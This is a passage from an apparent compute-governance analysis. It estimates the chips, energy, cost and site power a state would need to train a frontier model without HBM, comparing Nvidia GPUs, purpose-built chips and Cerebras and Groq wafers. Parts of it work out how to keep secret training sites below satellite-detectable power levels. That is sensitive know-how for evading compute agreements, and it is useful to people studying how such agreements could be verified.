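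A test on a very different task supports this. *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) compares ten graphics processors on software that filters data from particle collisions. An H100, which has HBM, processed 534 events per joule, only 12% more than the 476 of an RTX PRO 6000, which has GDDR. The smaller RTX PRO 4000, also with GDDR, processed 581. If HBM were the main reason for the H200's efficiency, the GDDR cards should have done much worse. The H200's large advantage in training more likely comes from how much matrix arithmetic it can do per watt, which this software may hardly use.

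The RTX PRO 4000 processed 22% more events per joule than the RTX PRO 6000, but it would take 2.7 of them to match the larger card's speed. A state with plenty of cards but little power could similarly save electricity by using more cards and running each one more slowly.

### How the penalty changes with utilisation and a newer rival

Halving the utilisation from 30% to 15% doubles the number of cards but shouldn't quite double the energy, because each chip draws less power when it does less work. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs, each on a single chip, across six types of chip. Within each type, power rose roughly in a straight line with utilisation, but from a starting point well above zero. With the smallest batches, utilisation fell to about 1%, while power stayed at about 60% of its level with the largest batches,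 where utilisation was 28% to 44%.

A straight line between those two points implies that a card at 15% utilisation draws about a fifth less power than at 30%. The run would then use about 1.6 times as much energy, and the RTX PRO 6000's penalty would rise from 2.3 to about 3.7. These figures are rough because Enskat and Wiesner found that the smallest batches don't fit the line well, and a card waiting for the network may behave differently from one waiting for memory. A server that stops completely draws even less power, but a run waiting to restart after a failure still uses a good deal of electricity. Newkirk and colleagues use a figure of 1.8 kilowatts for an idle H100 server, about a quarter of what it draws in training.

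The penalty is also higher if the rival has newer chips. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that a B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 1.32 times as many tokens per second per watt as the previous generation. Based on that result, the penalty relative to a B200 is about 3.0 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 6.4 for the RTX 5090. The rated figures used earlier implied a larger improvement of nearly 1.5 times. The measured improvement may be smaller because such a small model does not use all of a B200's speed.

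### The power a limited breach needs

A state has to keep each site below about 10 megawatts to hide it from satellites. Including servers, network and cooling, a limited breach that uses 10^25 FLOP over 100 days would draw about 3.6 megawatts on H200s, 5 on purpose-built chips, 8 on RTX PRO 6000s and 18 on RTX 5090s.

Without HBM, a state could therefore still fit the whole run into one site below 10 megawatts with RTX PRO 6000s at 30% utilisation. At 15%, the same cards would draw 12 to 15 megawatts, so the state would have to use two sites or take longer. With RTX 5090s, it would need at least two sites even at 30%. The reference run would be much harder to hide, because it would fill eighteen 10-megawatt sites even on H200s and more than forty on RTX PRO 6000s.

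## Calculating the cost

The cost penalty depends at least as much on the prices chosen as on the hardware. At the prices used in *Puro-2B*, the reference run costs half as much on RTX 5090s as on H200s. If a state buys the cards and builds a data centre for them, the run costs more than twice as much. For a state with its own chip factories, the relevant figure is the cost of making the chips, so neither estimate applies.

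### Rental prices

Luo and colleagues give hourly prices for August 2026. Each cost in the table is the hourly price multiplied by the number of chips and the 2,400 hours in 100 days.

| Chip | Number | Price per hour | Cost of the reference run | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 146,000 | $4.00 | $1.40 billion | 1 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 383,000 | $1.89 | $1.74 billion | 1.2 |
| RTX 5090 | 921,000 | $0.31 | $0.69 billion | 0.5 |

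The RTX PRO 6000 is slightly cheaper to rent than the H200 per unit of peak throughput, so its cost penalty of 1.2 comes entirely from its lower utilisation, 30% instead of 40%. At 15% utilisation, the run would cost $3.5 billion on RTX PRO 6000s and $1.4 billion on RTX 5090s. The baseline could be cheaper on H100s, which have the same peak throughput as H200s but less memory. Luo and colleagues price the H100 at $3.25 an hour. If the run fits on H100s at 40% utilisation, it would cost $1.14 billion, and the RTX PRO 6000's penalty would rise to 1.5.

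The table's figure for the RTX 5090 is misleading because it uses an owner's cost, while the figures for the other chips use market rents. Luo and colleagues took the H200 and RTX PRO 6000 prices from a public rental platform. They found no such market for the RTX 5090, which they attributed to Nvidia's licence terms, so they calculated what their own cards cost them. With hardware and electricity costs spread over five years, an eight-card server comes to about 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month. Some private providers confirmed similar rents, so a small customer might pay that little. The comparison is still uneven, because a market rent also covers the provider's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip.

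None of these prices includes the network. Luo and colleagues treat its cost as marginal, but for the reference run it is too large to leave out. A state also couldn't buy 921,000 RTX 5090s at the price a university pays for a few dozen, because an order that size would raise the price of the cards and probably of the graphics memory in them.

### Buying the machine

A fairer comparison uses the cost of owning each chip. Over five years, Luo and colleagues' monthly figure adds up to about $13,200 per card. Electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour accounts for about $3,300 of that, leaving $9,900 for hardware. The estimate rounds this to $5,000 for the card and $5,000 for its share of the server, and uses the same server share for every chip.

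The estimate assumes that an H200 costs $30,000, the low end of the reported price range for Nvidia's newer B200. It assumes $10,000 for an RTX PRO 6000, which went on sale in 2025 at about $8,500, to allow for higher memory prices since then. The network costs roughly $5,000 per adapter, assuming $50,000 for a switch, $500 for an optical module and $1,500 for the adapter itself. The building, with its power supply and cooling, costs $10 million per megawatt. These are round figures, and the building cost is probably the least certain. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

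| Chip | Chips | Servers | Network | Building | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 7.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0.08 | 11.9 |
| RTX 5090 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 0.17 | 19.5 |

A state that builds a secret machine, uses it once and abandons it pays the full cost. Its penalty is 1.5 with RTX PRO 6000s and 2.5 with RTX 5090s. The three sets of chips cost about the same, so the difference comes from the rest of the system. Nearly a million slow cards need six times as many servers as the H200s and five times as much power.

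Most states would get more use out of the machine than that. A developer's experiments usually take several times as much computing as its final run, so the machine could be busy for years. If the equipment lasts five years and the building twenty, 100 days use up 5.5% of the equipment's life and 1.4% of the building's. The run then costs $380 million on H200s, $560 million on RTX PRO 6000s and $860 million on RTX 5090s, for penalties of 1.5 and 2.3. (These figures leave out staff, repairs and interest.)

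On this basis, an H200 costs its owner about $1.10 an hour, little more than a quarter of the market rent. An RTX 5090 costs $0.39 an hour, slightly more than Luo and colleagues' figure because this estimate includes the network and the building. The RTX 5090 appeared to save money because its ownership cost was compared with the H200's market rent. Even if the RTX 5090s were free, the run would cost 1.6 times as much as on H200s, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed cost of servers. If an H200 cost $40,000 instead of $30,000, the cost penalties would fall to factors of 1.2 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 1.9 for the RTX 5090.

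Electricity adds much less to the cost than equipment does. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the data centre's electricity bill for the run is about $35 million with H200s, $54 million with purpose-built chips, $81 million with RTX PRO 6000s and $170 million with RTX 5090s. Doubling the electricity price would barely raise the RTX PRO 6000's cost penalty of about 1.5. A state concerned about its energy use is therefore more likely to worry about detection or finding enough power stations than about the bill.

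A limited breach of 10^25 FLOP costs far less. The machine, if bought outright and used once, would cost about $150 million with H200s, $200 million with RTX PRO 6000s and $380 million with RTX 5090s.

### Why purchase prices are a poor guide

Nvidia's prices reflect what different customers will pay and are only loosely connected to what the chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the B200's production cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which are five to six times as high.

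The RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards use the same processor design. The RTX PRO 6000 has 64 GB more memory, which would have cost about $190 at 2025 prices, but it went on sale at more than four times the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999. The RTX 5090's limit on accumulation and smaller memory make it less attractive to companies that train models.

So part of the penalty on purchased cards depends on Nvidia's pricing and could change even if the hardware doesn't. A government with its own chip designers and factories doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

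### What the chips cost to make

Production cost depends on how many dies fit on a silicon wafer, what share of them work, how much memory each chip needs, and how the parts are joined. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and the two processor dies $900. Packages that fail add about $1,000, because the maker can't recover the dies and memory inside them.

AI Frontiers' estimate that HBM makes up half the production cost is therefore about right for the B200. Epoch AI estimates that, across all AI chips, HBM rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%.

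If HBM is half the cost of a chip, and the same amount of GDDR costs a fifth as much, replacing the HBM saves 40% of the chip's cost. A state could then make about 1.7 times as many chips for the same money, and would spend more on chips only if it needed more than that.

The saving can be larger, because a chip without HBM also avoids the expensive packaging and may carry less memory. Zhang, Ning and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Washington propose such a chip in *SPAD* (2025). It is designed for prefill and has 64 GB of GDDR7 and a BF16 peak of 1,920 trillion FLOP per second, nearly twice the H100's. They estimate that the die costs $301 and the memory $192, compared with $315 and $720 for an H100. The total is 48% of the H100's.

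The 48% figure is based on prices of $3 a gigabyte for GDDR7 and $9 for HBM. If HBM cost twice as much as GDDR7, the ratio would be 62%, and at four times it would be 39%. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the costs of packaging, masks (the patterns used to print a chip) and design. They simulated the chip instead of building it. In the simulation, it ran prefill only 8% faster than the H100 despite its much higher peak, mainly because its memory slowed the steps between matrix multiplications. Those steps take less time in a very wide model, so the chip might do better on the reference run. Still, its peak is above the roughly 1,600 trillion that GDDR7 can keep supplied, so a chip with a lower peak is the safer assumption.

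Estimates of HBM's price vary widely. Epoch AI uses $14 to $17 a gigabyte for HBM3E. *Sangam* (2025), which describes a different kind of inference hardware, prices six 16 GB stacks for an H100 at about $1,760 each, or $110 a gigabyte. That is about seven times Epoch's figure and looks like a mistake. If $1,760 were the price of all six stacks, the cost would be $18 a gigabyte, close to other estimates.

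### The production cost of each option

Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 in parts and manufacturing. Its other inputs give a rough breakdown. A wafer made on the 5-nanometre family of processes, which includes the H200's, costs about $17,500 and holds about 63 dies of the H200's size. If 60% of them work, each working die costs about $460. The 141 GB of HBM costs about $2,120 at $15 a gigabyte, which leaves $900 for packaging, losses and the board.

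The same method gives a cost for each chip without HBM. All three have dies of about 750 square millimetres, which cost about $420 each. The estimate uses Zhang and colleagues' price of $3 a gigabyte for GDDR7. It also assumes that the purpose-built chip has 64 GB, that ordinary packaging costs $80, and that the board and other parts cost $400.

| Chip | Die | Memory | Packaging, board and other parts | Total per chip | All chips for the reference run | Penalty |
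|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $460 | $2,120 | $900 | $3,480 | $510 million | 1 |
| Purpose-built, GDDR7 | $420 | $190 | $480 | $1,090 | $230 million | 0.45 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $420 | $290 | $480 | $1,190 | $460 million | 0.9 |
| RTX 5090 | $420 | $100 | $480 | $1,000 | $920 million | 1.8 |

The purpose-built chips cost less than half as much to make in total as the H200s, even though the run needs 212,000 of them instead of 146,000. The extra dies add about $22 million, while the cheaper memory saves about $270 million. The RTX 5090s cost more in total than the H200s. Their memory is $220 million cheaper than the H200s' HBM, but the extra dies add $320 million, and 775,000 extra boards and packages add about the same amount.

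The savings are smaller when the baseline is the newer B200. A run on B200s needs about 58,000 chips, which would cost $370 million to make at Epoch's figure of $6,400 each. The cost penalty is then 0.6 for the purpose-built chip, 1.2 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 2.5 for the RTX 5090.

Poor yield has a limited effect on the total cost because the die is a modest part of it. If only 20% of the purpose-built dies worked instead of 60%, each good one would cost about $1,250, and the chips for the run would cost $410 million, still less than the H200s. The additional orders should not raise wafer prices much either. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers.

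### The rise in memory prices

The $3 and $15 per gigabyte are 2025 prices, and memory has since become far more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates from the market researcher Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% larger. The average price therefore rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

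HBM caused much of the memory shortage. Makers start HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of wafers, so each wafer they use for HBM leaves one fewer for phones, servers or graphics cards. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes how all three large makers have given HBM priority, SK Hynix most of all. By June, the shortage had spread to nearly every kind of memory (Han 2026, *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26*), so a state can't escape it by avoiding HBM.

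*記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) cites the research firm TrendForce, which finds that AI chips now drive most of the demand for GDDR7 graphics memory. Manufacturers keep their best production lines for server DRAM, so they make little GDDR7, and its price is still rising.

If GDDR7 rose as much as DRAM in general, it would now cost about $13.50 a gigabyte. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 a gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte. The H200 uses an older generation of HBM, so its price may be nearer the lower end. At these prices, GDDR7 would cost between a third and a little over half as much as HBM, up from a fifth in 2025.

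| Chip | All chips at 2025 memory prices | All chips at 2026 memory prices | Penalty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $510 million | $690 million to $1.1 billion | 1 |
| Purpose-built, GDDR7 | $230 million | $370 million | 0.3–0.5 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $460 million | $840 million | 0.8–1.2 |
| RTX 5090 | $920 million | $1.2 billion | 1.1–1.8 |

The change hurts the RTX PRO 6000 most, because the 383,000 cards have 37 million gigabytes of memory in total, while the H200s have 21 million. The purpose-built chips have only 14 million and keep their advantage.

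A state has to buy memory for the servers as well as the chips. At the same price per gigabyte, 1 TB of ordinary DRAM would cost about $13,500 per server, a third of the $40,000 assumed for everything in a server except the accelerators. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Slow graphics cards have another disadvantage here, because a machine built from them needs more servers and is therefore more exposed to these prices.

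Memory prices are still climbing, but more slowly. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that DRAM contract prices will rise 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) puts the rise at 10% to 15% for the fourth. The quarterly forecasts that EconoTimes reports for 2027 add up to a further 8% to 31% over the year. New factories will take time, and CSIS quotes Intel's chief executive as expecting no relief until 2028.

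Ma and Patterson expect a return eventually to the older pattern, in which HBM became 1.35 times as expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025 while an older kind of server DRAM fell to about half its 2022 price. If they are right, leaving out HBM will save more than it does now. An agreement that cut HBM production could unintentionally speed this up by freeing wafers for ordinary DRAM. The price of ordinary DRAM would then probably fall, making training without HBM cheaper.

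### A machine built around a purpose-built chip

Chip production is a small part of what a state would spend on a purpose-built machine. Designing the chip and making the masks might cost $500 million on an advanced process, more than the $370 million for the chips themselves at 2026 memory prices. Servers and the network would add $2.1 billion and the building $2.8 billion, for a total of about $5.8 billion.

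That is a quarter less than the $7.7 billion for a machine with purchased H200s, but the saving comes from not paying Nvidia's margin. Measuring the effect of losing HBM requires a comparison with a state that designs and makes its own equivalent of the H200. That state's machine would cost about $4.7 billion with HBM at $34 a gigabyte, the middle of the forecast range, so doing without HBM raises the cost by a factor of about 1.2. Most of this increase comes from the assumed difference in utilisation. If the purpose-built chip also reached 40% utilisation, its machine would cost about $4.5 billion, slightly less than the one with HBM.

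An old manufacturing process would add much more to the cost than the lack of HBM, as it does to the chip count. If its chips were only as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, a state would need about 618,000 of them at 30% utilisation, or 464,000 with HBM and 40% utilisation. The servers and network for the 618,000 chips would alone cost more than $6 billion.

Designing a chip makes little financial sense for a limited breach. The design work would cost $500 million, and the run needs only 4,200 of the chips, which would cost about $7 million to make. Using RTX PRO 6000s instead would cost about $200 million, including the data centre. A purpose-built chip is worth the expense only if the state plans a much larger run or has other uses for the design.

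## Redoing the estimate for machines that rely on on-chip memory

All the machines so far keep the model in some kind of DRAM. Cerebras and Groq instead build their chips around SRAM, which is much faster but holds little. Even a Cerebras chip, which is the size of a dinner plate, holds less than a third as much as an H200.

Groq gets around this by linking many small chips, each of which holds a piece of the model. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of Groq's first-generation chips in nine racks. Cerebras uses a whole, uncut silicon wafer as one processor. It can also keep the model in external DRAM and send it to the wafer one layer at a time.

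### The speed of a wafer

Cerebras advertises its current wafer, the WSE-3, at 125,000 trillion FLOP per second. That figure assumes sparsity, and the company's marketing gives no dense figure. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, divide the advertised figure by eight, the sparsity factor Cerebras assumes, and get 15,600 trillion, about as much as 16 H200s. XPU.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* instead gives a factor of ten, which would make the dense figure 12,500 trillion.

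Gwennap puts the older WSE-2 at 7,500 trillion in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, and XPU.pub reports that the WSE-3 has twice the 16-bit hardware. That gives about 15,000 trillion for the WSE-3, so 15,600 is probably close. If 12,500 were right, every wafer count below would rise by a quarter.

Utilisation is harder to estimate because XPU.pub found no Cerebras results in MLPerf, the standard industry benchmark. The best clue is Cerebras's claim, reported by TechPowerUp, that 2,048 systems could train Llama 70B in a day. The version available at the time, Llama 2, took about 8.4×10^23 FLOP, so each wafer would have to sustain about 4,700 trillion FLOP per second, or 30% of its dense peak. This is an unmeasured projection, but it matches the 30% used for the other machines without HBM.

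### Holding the whole model on the chips

The reference model's parameters take up 4 TB, and its full training state, including gradients and optimizer data, takes up 32 TB. The table shows how many chips are needed to hold one copy of the model, and how many are needed to do the arithmetic for a 100-day run at 30% utilisation. The first Groq chip has a peak of 188 trillion FLOP per second. The dash marks a missing 16-bit figure for the newer Groq chip.

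| Chip | SRAM | To hold the parameters | To hold the full training state | To do the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 91 | 730 | 12,300 |
| Groq, first chip | 230 MB | 17,400 | 139,000 | 1.03 million |
| Groq, newer chip | 500 MB | 8,000 | 64,000 | – |

Memory capacity sets a minimum number of chips, but the reference run needs far more than that for its arithmetic. Smaller runs can be limited by memory instead, because at 20 tokens per parameter the memory a model needs grows with the square root of training compute, while the arithmetic grows in direct proportion. A 100-day run needs more chips for memory than for arithmetic if it uses less than about 2×10^24 FLOP on wafers or 9×10^24 FLOP on first-generation Groq chips. A limited breach would need about 20,000 of those Groq chips to meet either requirement.

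The reference run is still awkward to fit into SRAM because one layer's 12.9 billion parameters and their gradients take 52 GB, more than a wafer holds. Three wafers could share each layer, one for attention and two for the rest. A copy of the model would then take 465 wafers, and the whole machine would hold 26 copies. Parameters, gradients and a share of the optimizer's data would fill 19 GB of each wafer's memory.

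The remaining 25 GB is too little for the activations, which would take about 60 GB even with each sequence split into sixteen slices. Full recomputation cuts that to about 10 GB but adds a third to the arithmetic. To reach 30% utilisation, the wafers would then have to run at 40% of their peak. The layout works in theory, but no published run of this size uses anything like it.

### Streaming the parameters from outside

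Cerebras has another method, weight streaming, which removes the capacity limit. Like MegaTrain, it keeps the parameters and optimizer data in ordinary server DRAM and copies in one layer at a time. But in weight streaming, separate servers send each layer to every wafer at once, in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. Each wafer works on its own share of the batch, and the network sums their gradients on the way back to the servers.

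Only the layer in use has to fit on the wafer, so external DRAM limits the size of the model. Cerebras offers up to 1.2 petabytes of it and advertises support for models of up to 24 trillion parameters. A single wafer could in principle train the reference model, but at 30% utilisation it would take more than 3,000 years.

The limit moves from memory capacity to the bandwidth of each wafer's connection. In a 100-day run, a batch takes 10.4 seconds, during which every wafer has to receive the 4 TB of parameters twice. That requires about 770 GB/s, but a WSE-3 has 150 GB/s, so receiving the parameters would take 53 seconds per batch. With about 833,000 batches, the run would last at least 514 days. The state could not shorten this by buying more wafers, because each wafer would do less computation but still have to receive all the parameters.

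Cerebras's newer system, the CS-4, runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed and doubles this bandwidth (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*). That would cut the minimum to 257 days, just under the 8.6 months calculated earlier as the longest sensible run. Sending the parameters as 8-bit numbers would halve the minimum for both systems.

A state couldn't easily increase the bandwidth by redesigning the wafer. As Xie and colleagues explain, the factory prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, and the copies have to be identical for their wiring to join up. Extra link circuits would therefore appear in every copy, including those in the middle that can't reach an edge. Cerebras is working on a second wafer with optical links that would be bonded on top of the first.

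Streaming suits a limited breach much better. The 290-billion-parameter model takes 0.58 TB, and a batch lasts about 34 seconds, so each wafer has to receive about 34 GB/s. The wafers would also have to send stored activations to the external DRAM and fetch them back, but with full recomputation this adds only about two seconds in each direction. To finish the reference run in 100 days, the state would have to keep the parameters on the wafers and deal with the difficulties of that layout.

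### Power, energy and cost

One CS-3, the system built around a WSE-3, uses 23 kilowatts, according to a Cerebras executive quoted by DCD. This estimate uses Xie and colleagues' figure of 25 kilowatts. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers and draws 125 to 135 kilowatts. Its advertised peak is also for sparse computation, as The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* confirms, so the estimate again divides the peak by eight.

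Price is the least certain input. DCD reports that a system is believed to cost $2 million to $3 million, and *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* mentions two first-generation systems sold for $5 million. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server now cost $450,000. Cerebras (2026) reports a gross margin of 39% for 2025 in its IPO prospectus, which would imply a price of about $740,000. The table uses that price for each wafer, since Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4's parts to cost about the same per wafer. The assumptions for the network, cooling and building are unchanged.

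| | H200 | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or wafers | 146,000 | 12,300 | 6,200 |
| Total power | 184 MW | 370 MW | 325 MW |
| Energy over 100 days | 440 GWh | 900 GWh | 780 GWh |
| Energy penalty | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cost of machine and electricity | $7.7 billion | $13 billion | $8 billion |
| Cost penalty | 1 | 1.7 | 1.05 |

At $2.5 million per system, the CS-3 machine would cost about $35 billion, and the penalty would be 4.5. Nvidia's margins are also a large part of why the penalty for the CS-4 is low. If one state made its own wafers and another made its own equivalent of the H200, the first would pay 2.1 times as much as the second for CS-3s and 1.4 times as much for CS-4s. This assumes that the first state makes its wafers for the cost of the parts, plus $500 million for design.

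The machine uses twice as much energy despite its efficient memory, because memory takes only a small share of the energy in pre-training and making it more efficient saves little. The wafer also does little arithmetic for its size. Half of the silicon is SRAM, and XPU.pub notes that Cerebras uses a mesh of tiny arithmetic units where competitors use large matrix units, which do more operations per watt and per square millimetre. A WSE-3 has less than a third of the H200's throughput per square millimetre.

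The energy figure may still be too low, because cooling could take more than the 20% assumed. Cerebras's site in Oklahoma chills water to 5°C and delivers it to the wafers at about 21°C, while Nvidia's current racks accept water at up to 45°C and can often run without chillers.

The energy estimate for Groq's first chip is rough. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives 1 to 3 joules per token when the chips run a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 7 to 21 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the reference run would use 1,000 to 3,000 gigawatt-hours before cooling. The low end is more likely because training keeps the arithmetic units busier than inference does. But Groq designed these chips for inference, and a million of them would fill about 16,000 racks.

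A limited breach would take about 250 CS-3s, which would draw about 7.5 megawatts and cost about $260 million. Like the RTX PRO 6000s, they would fit on one site below 10 megawatts, but they would cost slightly more. The external memory servers would add a little to both the power and the cost.

### What these machines have trained

Cerebras's prospectus names several training customers, including the Emirati company G42 and Sandia National Laboratory. It says Cerebras and its partners have trained some of the industry's largest models, but it doesn't give their compute. Cerebras's own 2023 model, Cerebras-GPT, has 13 billion parameters and took about 2×10^22 FLOP to train. G42 has since developed Arabic models of up to 70 billion parameters on Cerebras machines. Training a model of that size on two to three trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the compute in a limited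 breach and a five-hundredth of that in the reference run.

The clusters have been small too. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* describes plans for Condor Galaxy 3, a cluster of 64 CS-3s. It could do about 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. Cerebras reports more than 100 exaflops of deployed compute in its prospectus. If that figure is for sparse compute, like the company's other figures, it is equivalent to about 800 CS-3s, which together would need more than four years to complete the reference run.

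Other SRAM-based designs provide even less evidence. Graphcore, a British company whose chips had large on-chip memories, struggled commercially and was sold in 2024. Tesla built its Dojo machine to train driving software and disbanded the team in 2025. Neither company's design is known to have been used to train a language model with even 10^24 FLOP.

This could change, because OpenAI has ordered 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for delivery by 2028, about twice what the reference run needs. OpenAI wants it for a different purpose, answering users quickly, and Cerebras now markets the CS-4 for that as well.

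### Making them without a leading-edge factory

TSMC makes the WSE-3 on a 5-nanometre process, so a state that can't buy from TSMC would need to make its own version on an older process. At 7 nanometres it would lose little memory. Cerebras's wafers held 44 GB at 5 nanometres, 40 GB at 7 and 18 GB at 16. According to Xie and colleagues, SRAM cells have essentially stopped shrinking since the 5-nanometre process, so a state stuck at 7 nanometres would not fall much further behind in capacity. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on a later wafer, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

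The loss in arithmetic is larger. The reference run would need 25,700 wafers at the WSE-2's 7,500 trillion FLOP per second and would draw about 720 megawatts, 3.9 times the power of the H200 baseline.

Poor yield, on the other hand, matters much less for wafer-scale chips than for ordinary ones. A factory where only 20% of H200-sized dies work has about 0.2 defects per square centimetre, which comes to roughly 90 defects on a whole wafer. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores and uses only 900,000 of them, so it can route around defective cores with a huge margin. Xie and colleagues report that nearly all of the wafers end up in working systems. (A defect in shared wiring or power lines could do more damage than one in a core.)

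This could make wafer-scale chips attractive to a state whose chip factory has low yields. At 7 nanometres, the run would need about 618,000 conventional chips of the A100's speed. Those would take about 16,000 silicon wafers if 60% of the dies worked and 49,000 if only 20% did, compared with 25,700 for wafer-scale chips. Wafer-scale chips need less silicon when the conventional yield is below about 38%.

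The rest of the system is harder to copy. The factory has to run wires across the strips where it would normally cut the wafer, and make custom masks for each batch to route around its defects. Engineers have to supply more than 20 kilowatts to one piece of silicon and cool it, while keeping it from cracking as it expands. Cerebras's founders conceived the design in 2015 and delivered their first systems in 2020. A state starting now could learn from their published work, but would probably still need several years before it could begin a training run.

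## Putting ranges on the estimate and checking it for errors

With RTX PRO 6000 cards, the reference run needs 2.6 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much energy as with H200s, and it costs 1.5 times as much. Each figure is a product of several uncertain inputs, so an error in any input changes the result by the same proportion.

### Low, central and high values

The table gives three values for each input. The "low" value is the one that makes the penalty lowest, so the low case has the highest utilisation without HBM. The low and high values are judgements, each set so that the true value has roughly a one in ten chance of lying beyond it. Power, price and energy overhead are relative to the H200's.

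| Input (low / central / high) | RTX PRO 6000 | Purpose-built chip |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation without HBM | 40% / 30% / 15% | 40% / 30% / 20% |
| Utilisation of the H200 baseline | 30% / 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% / 50% |
| H200's peak ÷ this chip's peak | 1.96 | 1.0 / 1.09 / 1.6 |
| Rated power per unit of peak throughput | 1.1 / 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.0 / 1.13 / 1.4 |
| Energy overhead of servers, network and cooling | 0.95 / 1.02 / 1.2 | 0.95 / 1.0 / 1.15 |
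| Price per chip | 0.21 / 0.33 / 0.5 | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.5 |
| Server share per chip, and the same again for the network | $3,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 | $3,000 / $5,000 / $8,000 |
| Building, per megawatt | $7 / $10 / $15 million | $7 / $10 / $15 million |
| Run length | 260 / 100 / 100 days | 260 / 100 / 100 days |

The baseline's 40% utilisation also needs a range. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of large clusters inside Nvidia, where training jobs averaged about 20% over two weeks. The paper describes 35% to 50% as healthy. A carefully tuned frontier run should beat an average over hundreds of users, so the low value here is 30%.

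For the purpose-built chip, a peak ratio of 1.6 means its designers reach only about two-thirds of Nvidia's throughput per square millimetre. The chip's utilisation goes no lower than 20%, because its links are faster than a graphics card's and the run has fewer chips that can fail. The low power figure applies to LPDDR soldered close to the processor, and the central figure applies to GDDR7. The price ratio compares the chip's price with what an H200 would cost a state that made its own H200s. The high ratio of 0.5 assumes HBM costs only $15 a gigabyte, the contract price in *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026). That work puts HBM at 35% to 45% of an accelerator's manufacturing cost, somewhat less than the half assumed earlier.

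The ranges below exclude run length because the state chooses it. At 260 days, about the longest sensible run, the RTX PRO 6000's chip penalty would fall from 2.6 to 1.0.

### Combining the errors

Errors in a product of ratios are easiest to handle as logarithms. A penalty that is twice too high and one that is half what it should be are equally wrong, and on a logarithmic scale they lie equally far from the truth. On an ordinary scale they don't. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would suggest a penalty where the evidence is evenly balanced. Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum:

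ln(penalty) = ln(input 1) + ln(input 2) + …

If the inputs are independent, the error in the sum is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. The next table applies this rule to the RTX PRO 6000's energy penalty. For each input, it lists the factor by which the low or high value changes the penalty, then the logarithm of that factor.

| Input | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation without HBM | × 0.75 (−0.29) | × 1.6 (+0.47) |
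| Rated power per unit of throughput | × 0.65 (−0.43) | × 1.31 (+0.27) |
| Utilisation of the baseline | × 0.85 (−0.16) | × 1.25 (+0.22) |
| Servers, network and cooling | × 0.93 (−0.07) | × 1.18 (+0.16) |
| Combined | −0.54, or ÷ 1.7 | +0.61, or × 1.8 |

The energy penalty is therefore 2.3, with a range of 1.3 to 4.2. Multiplying all the low values together would give 0.9, and all the high values 7.0, but four independent one-in-ten chances coincide only once in 10,000 times. A computer simulation that drew each input at random many times should give about the same range as the hand calculation. (The match is exact only if the errors are symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, and these are slightly lopsided.)

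The factor of 1.6 for halving the utilisation, calculated earlier, is uncertain. Enskat and Wiesner studied only runs whose speed is limited by arithmetic, and they don't expect the same linear relationship when memory is the limit.

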